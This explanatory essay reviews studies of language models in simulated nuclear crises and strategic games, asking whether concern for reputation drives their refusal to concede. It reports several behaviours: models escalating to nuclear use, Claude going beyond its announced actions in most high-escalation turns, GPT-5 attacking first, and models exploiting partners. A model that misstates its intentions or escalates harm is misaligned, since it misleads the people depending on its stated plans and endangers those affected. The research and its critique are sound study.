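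GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline. One of its two all-out wars began on turn 19 of 20, after mostly restrained play against Gemini. GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, and a random accident in the simulation turned them into all-out war. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had a record of doing less than it threatened.

Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had planned this surprise. Its written reasoning on that turn was about the approaching deadline and the territory it was losing, which fits a late change of plan better than a long deception.

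Claude's record was misleading in a different way. Its mild actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time, but at higher levels of escalation it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 percent of cases. Opponents could see this pattern in the record but did not adapt to it.

### Did concern for reputation cause the escalation?

The paper's appendices give good reason for doubt. Claude's remark about rivals worldwide comes from a scenario in which a rising power challenges a declining one. The remark is close to a paraphrase of Payne's instructions for that scenario, which state that for the declining power, "Backing down triggers a cascade of challenges globally." In another scenario, he told the models that allies were watching and would defect if their leader looked weak. He also gave each leader a personality, with a list of concerns that begins with credibility for one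 and the prestige of the state for the other.

Johnson and his advisers had to judge for themselves how much a retreat from Vietnam would harm American credibility. In these scenarios, Payne told his models that backing down would do enormous harm to credibility, so they did not have to estimate it. Refusing to back down was a reasonable choice on that premise.

The scoring also favored escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. A model that made a concession would therefore usually lose territory even if nobody else was watching. Threats to destroy cities gained much less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so the rules rewarded using one.

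Differences between the scenarios allow a rough test of whether the models never conceded mainly because they feared for their reputation. In one scenario, the two states compete for mineral deposits, and whoever holds more territory after 15 turns gets everything. Its instructions mention no onlookers or later disputes. If reputation had been the main reason, we might expect at least a few concessions in those games, but there were none. The test is imperfect because the leaders' personalities, including their concern for credibility, stayed the same in every scenario.

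GPT-5.2's behavior is also hard to explain by reputation. Its instructions stressed onlookers most in the games without a deadline, but it escalated least in those. It typically went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward in these games, whereas with a deadline it typically went as far as threatening to destroy cities. A player concerned with its reputation should escalate more without a deadline, since a reputation is worth less as the end approaches. Claude and Gemini each escalated about as much on average in both kinds of game. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also had different stakes, so the deadline may not fully explain GPT-5.2's change.

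Payne anticipates the objection that his Cold War setting primed the models. He replies that each model played both sides and that the same instructions produced very different behavior, from GPT-5.2's passivity to Gemini's unpredictability. The differences show that the instructions were not the only influence, but they don't explain why all three models refused to concede. The scoring rule probably explains that better than reputation does, because it applied in every game.

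### Other explanations for the escalation

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the text that LLMs learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy, including Schelling's, are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. An LLM may therefore have learned about resolve largely from statements meant to deter an enemy.

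Panda and Reddie also call it a "category error" to use games between LLMs to study how people would fight a nuclear war. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne justifies the research partly by saying that LLMs already advise human strategists, though nobody is giving a chatbot control of missiles.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticizes the random accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the program would replace it with one up to three steps more extreme, and never with a milder one. Two of the three all-out wars happened because the program replaced a less extreme action that GPT-5.2 had chosen. Payne reports this, but he also writes in one place that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to go that far.

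As the post says, the accidents exaggerate how willing the models were to start an all-out war. But the accidents can't explain the lack of concessions, because they affected only choices that were already at the nuclear level. The post's brief remark that aggression tended to win in Payne's game is more relevant to reputation.

Another complaint, from a reader in a Hacker News thread started by nick238, *Shall we play a game?*, concerns the instructions in the code. The reader quotes a line that described nuclear options as potentially "important strategic tools when vital interests are at stake," and traces it to the version of the program that Payne used for the deadline games. If the other version lacked this line, the line could be part of the reason GPT-5.2 changed.

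*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) offers some evidence that the rules matter. League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, put AI players in charge of two nuclear states with a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they avoided it again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

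If the training text were enough to cause escalation, these players should have escalated in all three versions. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also acknowledge that their game differed from Payne's in both the goals and how players chose moves, so they can't tell which difference mattered.

### Attacks that could not build a reputation

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game. In each round, each agent chooses whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. An agent does best by attacking while the other does nothing. Mutual peace is second best, mutual attack is third, and doing nothing while the other attacks is worst. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played 20 games under each of four conditions, 320 games in total.

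| Condition | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown number of rounds | 81% |
| Two agents who know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two agents who can send messages, unknown number of rounds | 43% |

An attack in this game can't deter anyone later, because no rounds follow it and nobody else is watching. The agents still attacked in most games. Under the basic condition, 51 of the 52 attacks came in the first round. Agents that attacked tended to write that they couldn't trust the other side, wanted to exploit it, or wanted to avoid the worst outcome. LLMs can therefore be very aggressive even when they have no reputation for toughness to gain.

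They could build a reputation for peacefulness, however, and the length of the game affected its value. When agents knew there were exactly ten rounds, many reasoned backward from the last one, as Selten did with the chain store. The known end removed the reason to keep the peace, whereas in Selten's game it removed the reason to fight, and 60 of the 80 games ended in the first round. This suggests that LLMs can recognize when a reputation has no future value, although they may have been repeating a famous argument from their training text.

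Sonnet never attacked in the basic two-agent games, whereas GPT-5 attacked or came under attack in 96 percent of its games across all four conditions. In Payne's games, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4 was calculating and hawkish, while GPT-5.2 held back. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 are different versions, but the reversal suggests that an LLM's aggressiveness depends heavily on the game it plays.

### Reputation as a support for cooperation

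*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reputations help LLMs cooperate. Six models played four games in which each player gains by exploiting the others, but everyone does better if all cooperate. When they played once, all six models chose to exploit.

The researchers then tried four remedies. Some agents played repeatedly with the same partner. Others changed partners every round but could see each new partner's past behavior. A third group could let a neutral mediator decide for them, and a fourth could sign contracts to pay each other for cooperating. Contracts and mediators worked best. Cooperation that depended on repeated play fell drastically when partners changed, which is when a public record should be most useful.

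A record of hostile behavior does not show why it happened. If an agent refuses to cooperate with a known cheat, its next partner may mistake it for a cheat too, unless that partner can also see what the cheat had done before. Tewolde and colleagues therefore let agents also look up the history of a partner's earlier partners. In the same way, observers could think an agent is an aggressor when it has only refused to yield.

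Owners can also instruct their agents to be restrained. Tewolde and colleagues describe earlier attempts to make LLMs more cooperative by giving them a kinder personality or asking them to think about the long term, but object that this works only if every owner chooses to do it. Payne ran all his games in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether writing the instructions in Japanese makes LLMs more reluctant to recommend a nuclear strike, because of cultural associations in Japanese text. Even if it does, a model might still refuse to concede in order to protect its reputation.

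All three models Payne tested now have successors. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) is designed to compare how frontier models handle escalation, proliferation and arms control. Such comparisons can show whether newer models escalate less, but not whether reputation is why they escalate.

### A test that would separate the motives

League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games with one fixed version of a model and a single scenario. They would vary whether the model has a set goal and whether it chooses its moves from a list, which would help show how much of the escalation comes from the rules. To find out whether an agent fights for its reputation, researchers would also have to vary who learns the outcome and whether more disputes will follow, while keeping the disputed issue the same.

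For example, an opponent could demand something worth 10 points from the agent. If the agent yields, it loses the 10 points. If it fights, it keeps them but loses 15 others, so fighting leaves it 5 points worse off in this dispute than yielding would. In some games this is the last dispute, and in others 20 more of the same size will follow. The games also differ in whether later opponents learn what the agent did. Later opponents must always be new, because a returning one would know what the agent did even in the games where this is kept from the others.

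With 20 later disputes, up to 200 points are at stake. If later opponents learn the outcome, fighting pays as long as it makes each of them more than 2.5 percentage points less likely to make a demand. In every other condition, an agent that wants only points should yield. Agents with other motives should behave differently:

| Condition | Wants later gains | Dislikes looking weak | Stands firm out of habit |
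|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, last dispute | Yields | Yields | Fights |
| Secret, more disputes to come | Yields | Yields | Fights |
| Public, last dispute | Yields | Fights | Fights |
| Public, more disputes to come | Fights | Fights | Fights |

The instructions should give the agent the same goal in every condition and tell it plainly who will learn the outcome and how many disputes remain. They should not mention credibility or weakness, and the scoring should not reward escalation for its own sake. Otherwise the experiment would have the same problem as Payne's.

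It would also need far more games than Payne ran. Suppose an agent fights in 50 percent of games when the dispute is public and more disputes will follow, and in 30 percent under each of the other conditions. Researchers would need about 170 games per condition, or nearly 700 for each model, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. League and Dawson note that AI players can play hundreds of games in hours.

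The same experiment could directly measure how much fighting deters later challengers, which historians of real crises can only estimate. After the first dispute, the researchers could show some later opponents a record in which the agent fought and others a record in which it yielded, then count how many in each group make a demand.
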